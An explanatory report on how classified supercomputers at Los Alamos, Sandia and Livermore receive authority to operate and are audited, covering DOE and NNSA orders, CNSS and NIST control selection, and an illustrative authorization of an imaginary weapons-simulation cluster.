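# Authorizing and Auditing Classified Computers at the US Nuclear Weapons Laboratories

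## The laboratories, their classified computers and the bodies that check them

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia, both based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Their scientists design the country's nuclear weapons, monitor those already in the arsenal, and do much of that work on classified supercomputers. Before a laboratory can operate one of these computers, a federal official must accept in writing the security risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Inspectors from inside and outside the Department of Energy (DOE) then check whether the safeguards work.

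An AI developer that trained its models on computers cut off from the internet would need somebody other than the builders to decide whether the system is safe enough to run, and somebody to check it afterwards. The weapons laboratories have long experience of this, but little of it is publicly documented. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the classified network at Los Alamos and put its specific examples of weaknesses in a classified report. The public version, GAO's *Information Security* (2009), contains only a summary.

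### Simulation in place of testing

In the absence of nuclear test explosions, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the laboratories, runs the Stockpile Stewardship Program. According to GAO, the program aims to keep the warheads and bombs in the arsenal safe, secure and reliable, and its methods include test data and computer modeling that can reveal problems affecting performance. Scientists at Los Alamos use the classified network to analyze nonnuclear experiments and to simulate how well weapons and their delivery systems would meet the military's requirements.

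A simulation of this kind needs the weapon's design as input, and its output also reveals something about the design, so the computers have to be classified along with the drawings. Much of a laboratory's other work has less need of classified computers. Los Alamos ran more than 175 programs in fiscal year 2007, including energy research and nonproliferation, but according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), the nuclear weapons science programs were the main users of the facilities that housed classified resources. Secret and open research take place at the same site, for the same employer, on separate networks.

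### Who owns, runs and oversees a laboratory

The federal government owns the laboratories, but a company or consortium, called the laboratory contractor, manages each site and employs its staff. The people who build and administer a classified computer therefore mostly work for the contractor, not the government. The University of California was Los Alamos's only contractor from the 1940s until June 2006. The consortium that then took over, Los Alamos National Security, LLC, consisted of the university, Bechtel National, Babcock and Wilcox, and a division of URS.

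NNSA has a federal field office, called a "site office" in older reports, at each laboratory to monitor the contractor day to day. NNSA is a separately organized agency within DOE and dates from 2000. GAO traces its creation to management problems in DOE's weapons programs, including security problems at the laboratories and large cost overruns. DOE's department-wide cybersecurity order, Order 205.1D (Department of Energy, 2024), preserves the NNSA Administrator's statutory power to set NNSA-specific policies unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them.

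NNSA uses that power in its own directives. *SD 200.1, Information Resources Management* (2023) sets out the authority of NNSA's chief information officer over information technology, including classified systems. *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program* supplements an earlier edition of the DOE order. A weapons laboratory therefore gets rules from both DOE and NNSA.

Neither layer has much effect on a contractor until it is in the contract. DOE attaches a separate list of contractor requirements to its cybersecurity order, and contracting officers write that list into each contract. The contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory outside the weapons complex, for example, includes a running table of DOE orders. The table gives the date each order took effect and, for later changes, the number of the contract modification that added it. It has entries as late as August 2026 and still lists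 Order 205.1D.

When DOE cancels an order, the contractor requirements already in a contract stay in force until someone changes the contract. Two laboratories could therefore, in principle, work under different editions of the same order at the same time, and anyone reading an old audit has to check which edition applied.

NNSA can also influence the contractor through its fee, which depends partly on a yearly grade, though in 2008 GAO thought the evaluation plans for Los Alamos did too little to reward lasting security improvements. Federal staff get some of their information about a laboratory from the contractor. The Department of Energy requires each contractor to maintain an "assurance system", a set of internal processes for finding and reporting its own deficiencies, and to share the resulting measurements with the federal overseers on site. This is sensible because the contractor's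 staff know the machines best, but a federal official who relied on those measurements alone would see only what the contractor had noticed and chosen to report.

### Classified information and national security systems

The government sorts classified information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure would do. Restricted Data is a separate legal category, based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, for classified information on nuclear weapons and special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). Information labeled "Secret-Restricted Data" is at the Secret level and in the Restricted Data category. Nuclear weapon design information generally has this label.

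Anyone reading such a document must have the right clearance and must also need the document for their job. The second condition is called need-to-know. DOE makes it more precise for nuclear weapon data with numbered "Sigma" categories, each covering a different kind of weapon information.

For example, GAO found in 2009 that the Los Alamos classified network had more than 3,900 computers and devices and about 3,800 users, at a laboratory with over 12,000 staff. Users could process information up to Secret-Restricted Data in Sigmas 1 through 13, 15 and 20. The laboratory barred Top Secret and Sigma 14 data from the network. The network also held a lot of less sensitive material, down to unrestricted public information, and the laboratory protected all of it at the Secret-Restricted Data level. Running and supporting the network cost about $433 million (in 2009 dollars) over fiscal years 2001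 to 2008, with the annual cost rising from about $20 million to $80 million.

Protecting everything at the highest level on the network is simple and spares the laboratory from drawing a separate perimeter around each kind of file. But it leaves all 3,800 users inside one perimeter. Separation from the outside world doesn't prevent a user from opening files in a Sigma category they have no business in, so the network needs internal controls to prevent it. The figures are seventeen years old, and the network may look quite different today.

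While classification levels attach to information, the label "national security system" attaches to the computer. The Department of Energy defines such a system as one that an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses for:

- intelligence activities
- cryptologic work related to national security
- command and control of military forces
- an integral function within a weapon or weapons system
- support of military or intelligence missions

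The definition also covers systems that a statute or executive order requires the government to keep classified. DOE designates all its classified systems as national security systems, so a laboratory does not have to decide whether a classified computer that simulates a warhead counts as part of a weapons system.

The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, is responsible for the special rules that come with this designation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) kept the statutory definition of a national security system and re-established the committee, with members from the Department of War, the intelligence community, the Office of Management and Budget and the National Security Agency. DOE has no seat, although it owns some of the most sensitive systems the rules cover. The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum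 8, issued in 2022, which DOE's 2024 order still cites.

The director of DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, or a delegate, authorizes DOE systems that fall under the intelligence community, including those at the laboratories. The same office approves the operation of systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material with extra limits on access. Different officials may therefore authorize two classified computers at the same laboratory under different directives, and an audit of the weapons network cannot be taken as evidence about the intelligence systems.

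### Authority to operate

Authority to operate is a federal official's written permission to run a computer system. The Department of Energy and others also call it "authorization to operate." The department defines the underlying decision as one by a senior federal official to let the system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation, based on an agreed set of security controls. The person who makes this decision, called the authorizing official, must be a federal employee. Contractors therefore cannot approve their own systems and must have the official's approval before operating them.

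It is tempting to read the permission as a certificate that the system is secure, and I suspect many readers of audit reports do.

 

The official who signs an authority to operate may know that the system still has uncorrected weaknesses. The signature records that a particular federal employee has judged the remaining risk tolerable, given the system's purpose. A system can therefore hold a valid authority to operate and still do badly when inspectors test it, without anyone having broken a rule.

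Older documents use the term "certification and accreditation" for this process. Certification was the evaluation of the controls, and accreditation was the official's decision to let the system run. The authorizing official was then called the designated approving authority. In July 2007, the Secretary of Energy ordered the Los Alamos contractor to fix its security problems, and one of the required actions was to "reaccredit all classified computer systems".

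The newer vocabulary spread after February 2010, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal computers, published its *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010). Defense and intelligence officials and the Committee on National Security Systems helped produce it, and the working group's acknowledgements include a DOE official who co-chaired one of the committee's subcommittees. NIST said in its announcement that the guide transformed certification and accreditation into a "Risk Management Framework" that addressed security from a system's first design through its daily operation. In another notice, NIST compared the old process to "an automobile checkup every three years".

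In 2011, the Department of Energy's *DOE O 205.1B* cancelled several older manuals, including the 2007 National Security System Manual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a separate agency, has likewise transferred the duties of its designated approving authority to an authorizing official.

The "accreditation" of 2007 had become "authorization" by 2024, but a federal official still reviews the remaining risk and accepts or refuses it. The two are less comparable in what should happen between decisions, because the newer framework calls for continuous monitoring where the older one relied on periodic review.

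### The overseers, and why they kept returning

Several bodies check the laboratories besides the field office. Enterprise Assessments is DOE's inspection office for security, cybersecurity and safety, independent of the offices that manage the laboratories. The Inspector General audits DOE from within but reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. GAO is outside the department and works for Congress. Under the 2026 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget, with support from the National Security Agency, oversees how civilian agencies such as DOE comply with the rules for national security systems.

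Repeated security lapses at Los Alamos gave inspectors ample reason to visit. GAO recounts that in 1999 a scientist there transferred classified information from laboratory computers onto unmarked disks and took them off the site. In 2000 the laboratory temporarily lost two pieces of electronic media that contained nuclear weapon design information and were used by DOE's Nuclear Emergency Search Team. In 2003 and 2004 it could not account for classified removable media such as compact disks and hard drives. This was at least a failure of record-keeping, but it does not establish that anyone stole them.

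All these cases involved objects that a person could carry, and in GAO's account none involved a break-in over a network. Separating the classified network from other networks would not have been enough to prevent them. After a contract employee unlawfully removed classified material in 2006, members of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked GAO to examine the classified network. GAO began the work in November 2008.

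## The rules a classified system must meet and how its controls are chosen

To judge the remaining risk in a classified computer, a federal official must compare it with the safeguards it should have. Several layers of rules determine those safeguards. The president sets policy for all national security systems. An interagency committee and NIST supply the security controls, which are individual safeguards such as logging or two-factor login. DOE and NNSA add requirements, each laboratory writes a plan for its site, and the contract makes these rules binding on the company that runs the computers.

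### Presidential policy since June 2026

Until June 2026, the top layer consisted of two documents. National Security Directive 42, issued in 1990, gave the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) its authority. National Security Memorandum 8, from January 2022, required national security systems to have at least the network protections that an earlier executive order required of civilian federal networks, according to the White House's *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum* (2022).

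President Trump rescinded both on June 12, 2026, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 12, *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*. The memorandum gave the re-established committee a chair from the National Security Council staff and required every agency that owns or operates a national security system to follow the committee's directives and standards. NIST's standards became the minimum for these systems unless the committee decides otherwise. The committee can also direct an agency head to take "any lawful action" on a system to counter a known or reasonably suspected threat.

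The memorandum designates the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as "National Manager" for these systems. The director sets the minimum requirements for cryptography, can examine an agency's systems for weaknesses after informing its chief information officer, and can issue emergency directives against substantial threats. These directives also apply to systems that someone else operates on an agency's behalf, as a laboratory contractor does.

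All this seems to be only partly an expansion of the NSA's authority, although HSToday described it as one in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Under the 2022 memorandum, the NSA's director could also issue "binding operational directives", and the Department of Energy required its sites to follow them. The new memorandum gave the committee 90 days to decide which of these directives to reissue as its own, after which the director must rescind the originals as appropriate. This moves the power from the director to a committee on which he has one of four seats, although the NSA still supplies the committee's permanent staff.

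Agency heads keep final responsibility for risk in their own systems, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*. Hemant Baidwan, a former chief information security officer of the Department of Homeland Security who now works for a vendor, told the outlet that the test would be whether missed deadlines are treated as "paperwork delays or actual risk decisions".

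The committee had 90 days, until about September 10, to review all its policies, directives and instructions, and it has up to another 90 to rescind or harmonize those it selects. The rules described below for choosing controls may therefore change before the end of 2026.

### The committee's instruction and NIST's catalog

Most of the method comes from two NIST publications. Special Publication 800-37 sets out the steps of the Risk Management Framework. Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of controls, each with a code. For example, AC-2 covers managing user accounts, and RA-5 covers vulnerability scanning.

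CNSS Instruction 1253, *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), adapts both to national security systems. It specifies which controls a system starts with and sets values that the catalog leaves open, such as time limits. Where it differs from NIST's publications, the instruction takes precedence.

CNSS issued the 2014 edition of Instruction 1253 under a 1990 directive that is no longer in force, and later editions may differ in detail. DOE's 2024 order still requires its sites to use the instruction to rate classified systems.

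### DOE's order

Order 205.1D, which the Department of Energy approved on April 30, 2024, applies the government-wide rules to the department. The department listed no successor as of November 2025, and the Fermilab contract still included the order in 2026.

Much of the order concerns internet-facing systems and covers phishing exercises, encrypted web traffic and cloud purchases. Other requirements matter just as much on an isolated network. Every user and program must have only the privileges it needs, and sites must record relevant events and know what their normal network traffic looks like. The Department of Energy also requires penetration tests on applicable systems and frequent exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. The authorizing official receives the exercise results.

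An attachment adds requirements for national security systems. A site must:

- rate each system by Instruction 1253
- use multifactor login, and encrypt data both in storage and in transit
- use cryptography that the NSA has approved, without which no new system may receive authority to operate
- protect Restricted Data under three further DOE orders, one of them specifically on nuclear weapon data
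- keep an inventory of its national security systems and of its "cross-domain solutions", the devices that pass data between networks at different classification levels
- report known or suspected intrusions to the National Manager through a designated contact

If the department cannot meet the multifactor and encryption requirement, the agency head must authorize an exception by the procedure in section 3 of the 2022 memorandum. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded that document, so the requirement is still in force but its exception procedure is not. DOE may have dealt with this internally.

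The order leaves a lot of practical detail to others. For instance, sites must fix or mitigate vulnerabilities within a time limit, but lower-level plans set the number of days. A site can also record a vulnerability in its corrective action plan or in a letter accepting the risk. Two laboratories could therefore comply with the order and leave the same vulnerability open for very different lengths of time.

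### NNSA's directive, the laboratory's plan and the contract

NNSA sets its own rules in Supplemental Directive 205.1, *Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (2017). It prescribes one risk-management approach for all of NNSA and has its own list of contractor requirements. It replaced several older policies, including one from 2008 on sending Restricted Data over SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network.

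In September 2025, NNSA still listed the directive as current, though it had not been updated since July 2017. The directive supplements the 2011 edition of DOE's order, which DOE had replaced twice by then.

Below the directive come the program plans. DOE has one for the whole department, and NNSA and DOE's other main divisions must each have one or adopt another division's. The laboratory contractor then writes a plan for its own site that is consistent with the plan above it. The site's plan must include a procedure for exceptions, under which the authorizing official can waive a requirement. The official who accepts a system's residual risk can therefore also excuse the site from some of the rules that define that risk. (Exceptions to CNSS requirements have to go through the committee's own process.)

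The last layer of rules is the contract, which requires the contractor to obtain authority to operate, keep each system within a documented level of acceptable risk, and pass the requirements down to its subcontractors. If the contractor fails to comply, the government can lower its fee, and breaking the rules on Restricted Data can also bring civil penalties under the Atomic Energy Act.

Under the order's contractor requirements, new rules from outside DOE don't bind the contractor until they go through a process involving the contracting officer and the contractor's assurance system. The contractor therefore doesn't have to respond to every new publication, but a rule can bind DOE for some time before it binds the people who administer the computer. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) treats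 contractors that operate such systems for an agency as covered by the June memorandum, but a laboratory may still wait for its contract to be updated.

### Rating, baseline, overlays and tailoring

Under Instruction 1253, the laboratory starts choosing controls by rating a system for confidentiality (keeping information from people who have no right to it), integrity (preventing improper changes) and availability (keeping the system usable when people need it). Each rating is low if a failure would do limited harm, moderate if the harm would be serious, and high if it would be severe to catastrophic. Because some missions involve expected losses, CNSS counts only harm "exceeding mission expectations" for the upper two ratings. For confidentiality, the laboratory must consider the worst case for every US organization that holds the same information.

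Elsewhere in the federal government, the highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system, a rule known as the high water mark. CNSS keeps the ratings apart, which gives 27 possible combinations instead of three levels. Each combination has a baseline, the set of controls that any one of its three ratings calls for. For a system with high confidentiality, moderate integrity and low availability, the baseline is

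C(high) ∪ I(moderate) ∪ A(low),

where C(high), for example, is the set of controls that a high confidentiality rating requires. Because this is a union, lowering one rating removes only those controls that neither of the other two ratings needs.

The baselines assume that insider threats exist and that sophisticated attackers may already be inside the organization. But CNSS did not design them to address cases where a system holds classified information, where a law requires special protection for its data, or where it exchanges data with networks at other security levels. The first two cases apply to any computer that holds nuclear weapon designs.

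Overlays fill these gaps with ready-made sets of controls to add or remove in particular circumstances. Each overlay includes questions for determining whether it applies. If two overlays conflict, the authorizing official decides what to do in consultation with the system's owner and others.

Finally, the laboratory tailors the set to the machine. It may remove a control only for a specific reason based on risk, which it records in the system security plan. If it will neither implement a control nor use a substitute, it must justify that decision in the plan too. Managers are not supposed to adjust the ratings to get a lighter or heavier set of controls. Lowering a rating for convenience would remove dozens of controls at once without the written reason for each that tailoring requires.

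### An illustrative example

Suppose that a laboratory plans a new cluster for simulating warheads, holding information up to Secret-Restricted Data. The cluster is imaginary, and so are its ratings:

| Objective | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | High | The files would help another state to design or defeat a weapon |
| Integrity | Moderate | A false result could mislead scientists, but they also compare simulations with experiments |
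| Availability | Low | An outage delays research, and interrupted jobs can start again |

The integrity rating is debatable, and an official who thought the comparisons would miss a subtle change might insist on a high rating. The laboratory then takes the High-Moderate-Low baseline, adds an overlay for classified information, and tailors the result.

Suppose the cluster becomes the only machine that can finish an urgent assessment of the arsenal, so its availability rating rises to moderate. In NIST's general baselines, which CNSS builds on, the higher rating adds requirements for an alternate storage site, an alternate processing site and emergency power. CNSS adds controls of its own, so the actual list would be longer and the exact difference between the two ratings might vary. The controls that protect the design files stay the same.

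An alternate processing site for this supercomputer would have to be a second supercomputer that can hold Restricted Data. The laboratory might tailor the control by arranging to use another weapons laboratory's machine. Under the high water mark, the confidentiality rating alone would have required the availability controls for a high-rated system from the start, and the laboratory would have had to justify removing them.

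### Why supercomputers fit the catalog badly

CNSS adopts NIST's assumption that systems are "general purpose in nature", but a supercomputer is quite unlike an office network. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes machines with up to tens of thousands of compute nodes, which are separate computers that work together over a fast network. It divides such a machine into four zones. Users log in through the access zone, and their calculations run in the computing zone. The data storage zone holds the files, and administrators control the whole system from the management zone.

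The nodes share file systems that can hold petabytes or exabytes of data. If every node scanned for malicious software in the usual way, thousands of nodes would read the same files. Just listing a directory with millions of files can make the storage stop responding.

Sharing also weakens access control. In most of these file systems, the operating system on each node enforces file permissions, so Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue computer that attached itself to the file system would have complete control of the data. On a weapons cluster, it could bypass need-to-know restrictions for every file in that storage.

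Security software can also hurt performance, because nodes often wait for one another's results and slowing one can delay many. A long calculation may also still be running when the deadline for installing a patch arrives.

The 2024 publication is a conceptual guide without a checklist. NIST followed it with an overlay, which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, released as a draft. They started from the 287 controls of NIST's moderate baseline, added one that limits simultaneous sessions, and wrote special guidance or discussion for 60 of the total. Some of the draft's advice was:

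| Ordinary control | Difficulty on a supercomputer | Advice in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scan every machine for vulnerabilities | Many nodes are identical | Scanning one of a group of identical nodes may be enough |
| Log security events | Parallel jobs record the same event many times | Remove duplicates, and log in most detail in the management zone |
| Encrypt traffic | Encryption between nodes may be impractical | Use a private internal network instead |
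| Run only listed software | Scientists constantly write new programs | Allow their programs without special privileges, and keep them out of the management zone |
| Patch by a deadline | Jobs may outlast the deadline | Set the timing by zone and handle long jobs specially |
| Keep users' data apart | Graphics processors may retain the last user's data | Clear the memory before the next user |

The advice on graphics processors closes a gap that an ordinary office network would rarely have. Most of the other advice relaxes a control, and some of it depends on conditions that somebody has to check. For example, an administrator can use a scan of one node to judge the others only if they are identical. If an intruder altered one node, a scan of another would miss the change, so the laboratory would need some other way to detect it.

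The Department of Energy (DOE) is stricter than NIST's draft in at least two places. It requires all "endpoints" to have software that detects and responds to attacks, and data in transit on national security systems to be encrypted. If compute nodes count as endpoints and traffic between them counts as transit, a weapons cluster that followed the draft would break DOE's order unless it had an exception. The procedure for getting an encryption exception disappeared in June.

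NIST published the final *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* on May 4, 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). It has the same moderate baseline and 60 tailored controls as the draft, though individual pieces of advice may have changed. Staff from all three weapons laboratories helped write it. They know these machines well, but lighter controls would also make work easier at their laboratories.

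The overlay does not automatically apply to a classified cluster. NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only with express approval from the officials who set policy for those systems. The June memorandum makes NIST's "standards" the minimum, but it is unclear whether a guideline such as the overlay counts as a standard. A weapons cluster would also have a high confidentiality rating, above the moderate level that the overlay starts from. For now, a laboratory can cite the overlay as a reason for tailoring a control, and the authorizing official decides whether the reason is good enough.

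## Obtaining and keeping authority to operate

The authorizing official receives a package containing the laboratory's reasons for changing or dropping controls, the test results, and a list of known weaknesses. DOE's 2024 order assigns duties to the people who prepare and judge this package, but it doesn't specify the sequence of steps. The DOE Office of Science's *Identifying Cyber Security Requirements for Classified Systems* (2011) lays out a sequence of nine steps. The Office of Science oversees civilian research laboratories and its procedure uses the older terms, so the procedure is a guide to the usual sequence but doesn't bind Los Alamos.

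Suppose the laboratory starts work in January 2027 on authorizing the imaginary cluster from earlier, which simulates warheads and has ratings of high, moderate and low. The dates and counts are invented and don't indicate how long it takes to authorize a real supercomputer.

### The official and the security officer

The head of each main division of the Department of Energy designates the authorizing officials for its systems. They must be federal employees with experience, some background in cybersecurity, and eligibility for whatever clearances the job requires. A new official must complete the department's training within 60 days of appointment and repeat it every year. The department doesn't forbid new officials from authorizing systems during those 60 days, so an official could authorize a classified system before taking the training.

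In 2011, the Office of Science was stricter about clearances and required its authorizing officials to hold one that matched the information on the system. They also had to understand why the laboratory needed the system and what would happen if it did not run. This is reasonable, because an official who thought only about security could avoid blame by refusing every system. But the official for a laboratory was a manager at the site office or at a federal support center, and a site office manager also has to care whether the laboratory gets its work done. The 2024 order likewise describes the authorizing official as having oversight of the contractor's operations, so the same person probably still feels pressure both to protect the information and to keep the work going.

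The authorizing official answers to the division head for keeping systems at an acceptable level of risk, and must document that level. The division head decides how much risk the division as a whole will tolerate. DOE's chief information security officer keeps a register of all authorizing officials, and the chief information officer's office can cancel a delegation that violates its documented standards.

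Approval authority may now pass through more people between the head of a division and the person who signs. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 205.1A* (2006) let the head of a division delegate approval to a senior federal official, who could not delegate it further. The 2024 order leaves each division to define further delegation.

Every system also has a security officer, who makes sure that the controls are in place. The contractor appoints this person for systems it operates. Under the Department of Energy's 2007 manual for national security systems, for example, alarms about possible violations went to the security officer, and only the officer and authorized administrators could read the audit records. On systems with Top Secret or Sigma 14 data, the computer had to stop when the storage for these records was full, and only the security officer could restart it.

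The security officer, a contractor employee, therefore had the power to keep a machine switched off even when the contractor wanted it running. It is unclear whether any officer used that power against an impatient program manager. The contractor pays the security officer, who provides much of the authorizing official's information about a system.

### Preparing the package

The system owner, who controls the budget or is responsible for the work the system supports, begins by drawing the authorization boundary. According to the 2007 manual, the boundary includes hardware, software, connections and firmware (a device's built-in software). The system security plan describes the boundary and usually includes a diagram of it.

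For the imaginary cluster, the owner includes 12 login machines, 1,500 compute nodes, 60 storage servers, 8 management machines and the network between them. The scientists' desktop computers stay outside under their own authority, as does a tape archive that serves several systems. The owner could have included the archive, but then every change to it would have counted as a change to the cluster.

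A small boundary is easier to test, but more connections cross it. DOE requires sites to have a process for writing agreements between connected systems, revising them after significant changes, and reviewing them at set intervals. The authorizing official approves these agreements. The cluster needs two, one for the desktops and one for the archive.

Next, the administrators inventory the hardware and software. The purchase records list 1,580 computers, but the administrators count 1,582. The extra two are a spare node and a vendor's diagnostic laptop left plugged in behind a rack. They could add either machine to the inventory and secure it like the rest, but they put the node in storage and return the laptop. Returning the laptop is easy because the cluster holds no classified data yet. A year later, the laboratory would have to assume it might contain weapon information.

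The owner then writes the system security plan, which explains how the system meets each control. In the Office of Science procedure, the owner also produces a threat statement, a risk assessment and contingency plans. Some controls, such as the guards at the gate, are common to the whole site, and the owner can rely on them instead of building new ones. The 2007 manual allowed a plan to cite another system's approved plan for such a control, but only after tests approved by the official confirmed that the control also worked in the new system. Suppose tailoring leaves the cluster with 400 controls, 130 of which it shares with the rest of the site.

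Rules can change while the owner is writing a plan. The NRC's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, a list for applicants seeking the agency's approval, tells them to use the most recent version of each document available 180 days before they submit. DOE's order has no such cutoff. A cutoff would help a laboratory that is halfway through a plan in late 2026, while the Committee on National Security Systems is reworking its instructions.

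The authorizing official approves the plan, ideally before the laboratory installs anything expensive. The administrators and the vendor then put the controls in place. If a control doesn't work as the plan describes, they can repair it, replace it or leave it out, and the owner updates the plan to match.

Under the Office of Science procedure, the owner writes the test plan and tests the controls, and so checks their own work. A certification agent records the results, compiles all the documents and sends a signed certification to the official. The 2007 manual was no better. It defined the certifier as the certification agent "and/or" the approving authority, so one official could have evaluated a system and then accepted its risk. This seems to conflict with separation of duties, the rule that no one person may both perform and approve a security-relevant action.

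A control in NIST's catalog calls for independent assessors. The 2024 order requires division heads to ensure that somebody conducts and documents security assessments, but it does not specify who. For the cluster, the laboratory picks a team from another department. The team had no part in building the cluster, but it works for the same contractor as the builders.

The testers must also choose how much to examine. If they check 50 of the 1,500 compute nodes at random and 30 nodes have the wrong settings, the chance of missing every bad node is

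(1450/1500) × (1449/1499) × … × (1421/1471) ≈ 0.36.

Finding no errors in a sample of nodes would be weak evidence that all the nodes were correct, so the testers use a program to compare every node's settings with an approved copy and check only a few nodes by hand.

They find that 28 of the 400 controls don't work. The administrators fix 16 of these before the package goes to the official. Nine more go into the corrective action plan, each with an owner, resources and a date. For the last three, the laboratory asks the official to accept the risk without a fix. One of these failures is that an operators' console doesn't lock its screen automatically, but the console is in a guarded room where someone is always on duty.

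The package goes to the official in October 2027. It contains the security plan, the risk assessment, the test results, the corrective action plan, the contingency plan and the two connection agreements.

The cluster may need another signature besides the official's. Electronic equipment gives off stray signals that a spy could pick up from a distance. DOE deals with this risk, and with hidden listening devices, under a separate technical security program. If some of that risk remains, a designated authority must also accept it in writing.

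### Granting, limiting or refusing authority

| Decision | Typical reason | What the laboratory may do | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority | The official can tolerate the remaining weaknesses | Run the system within its boundary | Monitoring until the authority expires or a change requires a new decision |
| Authority with conditions | A weakness is serious, but the laboratory can repair it soon | Run the system subject to limits or deadlines | Unrestricted authority for the rest of the period once the laboratory meets the conditions |
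| Refusal | The risk outweighs the need for the system | Not operate the system | Repairs and a new package, or cancellation |
| Withdrawal | The laboratory has not made promised repairs, or the risk has grown | Stop a system that was already running | A new decision after the repairs |

On November 1, 2027, the official grants the cluster authority to operate with conditions, because two weaknesses are too serious to leave for the ordinary schedule. The graphics processors keep one user's data in memory when the next user's job begins, and the log server loses records when a large job starts. The laboratory has 180 days to fix both. Until it does, each node with graphics processors may run jobs for only one project, so that any leftover data stays among people with the same need-to-know.

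The authority lasts three years, until October 31, 2030. DOE's 1999 and 2007 manuals for classified systems both set three years as the standard limit. The 2024 order doesn't set a length for the whole department, so it would have to come from the division's own plan.

The laboratory completes the repairs on April 20, 2028, and the official issues unrestricted authority for the rest of the original three-year period, a little over 30 months. The contractor therefore gains no extra time from a slow repair.

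But DOE sets no maximum length for the conditional stage. Its order only recommends "sufficient time" to satisfy the conditions. An official who allowed two years for a repair, with no limit on use in the meantime, would in practice have granted full authority. This official's decision is different because the one-project rule reduces the risk from the first day and gives the laboratory a reason to hurry.

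CTTSO, a Defense Department office that funds counterterrorism technology, warns its vendors that a denial of authorization can add cost, delay delivery or end a project. The timing makes this worse for a supercomputer, because the government has already paid for the machine when the package arrives, and the machine loses value while scientists wait to use it. An official who objects to the plan early can get the design changed easily, but the same objection months later may leave a choice between an idle computer and a risk that nobody likes. I therefore expect officials to approve systems with conditions far more often than they refuse them, though the published rules don't show how often they do either.

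This is a reason to involve the official early, but an official who has approved the plan and discussed it with the contractor for months is partly judging their own advice when the package comes in.

The DOE Office of Science let its officials withdraw an authority to operate "at anytime" if the laboratory did not complete its corrective actions promptly. The 2024 order has much more detail on extending authority than on withdrawing it. The contractor knows that withdrawing authority from a weapons cluster would stop work on the arsenal, so a narrower restriction, such as removing one group of users or one connection, is a more believable threat.

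### One plan for many systems

A weapons laboratory has many classified computers besides its supercomputers, and a lot of them are nearly alike. It could write a separate plan for each, or write one master plan for a standard configuration and add machines to the plan as they arrive.

In 2007, DOE's old rules required every national security system to be "covered by" a security plan, so a system could have its own plan or share one with others. The Office of Science had a master plan for each site, with further plans for types of system such as stand-alone computers and isolated networks.

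Suppose the laboratory has 240 identical stand-alone workstations. If the official needs six hours to read a package properly, separate approvals would take 1,440 hours, or 36 working weeks. Under a master plan, the official might spend 20 hours on a more careful reading, and the security officer might spend half an hour checking each workstation, for a total of 140 hours. The official may well also understand the master plan better than a routine package read for the two-hundredth time.

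The drawback is that any mistake in the master plan is now repeated on 240 machines. The official also no longer sees small differences between the machines, such as a workstation in a room that visitors pass through or one with a printer that the others lack.

The number of users can also affect which controls a computer needs. Under DOE's 2007 manual, a stand-alone computer with a single user did not need extensive technical protection, and each division decided which controls such machines needed. If several people used the computer one after another and nobody cleared it between users, it counted as a multi-user system and had to meet the manual's full requirements. Giving a second scientist the password could therefore make a workstation ineligible for its master plan.

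A master plan works when the official could predict from the plan alone how an unseen machine would do in a test. All the machines must have the same hardware, software and connections and hold the same kind of information, and someone must check each one before it is added to the plan. A machine that needs a page of explanation of its small differences should have its own approval.

The imaginary cluster gets its own plan because the laboratory has only one such cluster. Its 1,500 compute nodes are parts of one system inside one boundary, rather than separate systems under a master plan, and they are authorized or refused as a unit. A master plan would better suit the scientists' desktop computers.

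### Changes that need a new decision

A system keeps its authority to operate until the authority expires or something significant changes. This rule dates back to at least 1999, when the Department of Energy's *DOE M 471.2-2* let accredited systems continue operating until three years had passed or their security requirements changed significantly.

The 2024 order covers both changes to a system and new rules that alter what an unchanged system must do. If the Committee on National Security Systems raised its baselines substantially, many laboratory systems could need reauthorization at about the same time, and the same few officials would have to read all the packages.

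A significant change to the system or its surroundings can also require a new authorization. DOE does not define when a change is significant, and the authorizing official decides whether it requires a new authorization.

The administrators might make 1,100 changes to the cluster in a year, mostly patches, replacement disks and new user accounts, of which the security officer might pass six to the authorizing official. The official can only judge changes that someone reports. If an administrator adds a supposedly temporary network link without mentioning it, the official can't decide whether to allow it. The inventory and the automatic comparison of settings can help catch unreported changes, provided that someone looks at the results.

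In May 2029, halfway through the cluster's authority to operate, the laboratory proposes replacing 500 of the 1,500 compute nodes with newer ones that have a different make of graphics processor. It also proposes connecting the cluster to a storage system that a second classified cluster uses, so that scientists no longer have to copy files between the two.

The official could treat the new nodes as ordinary replacements, require a complete reauthorization, or keep the authority in force and order tests of whatever the nodes affect. Treating them as ordinary replacements would be a mistake because the software that clears the old processors' memory may not work on the new ones, and memory clearing was one of the two weaknesses that led to the conditions in 2027. But the new nodes hold the same information, have the same users and stay inside the same boundary, so a complete reauthorization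 is unnecessary. The official orders tests of the 85 controls that the new hardware affects and bars the new nodes from classified jobs until they pass.

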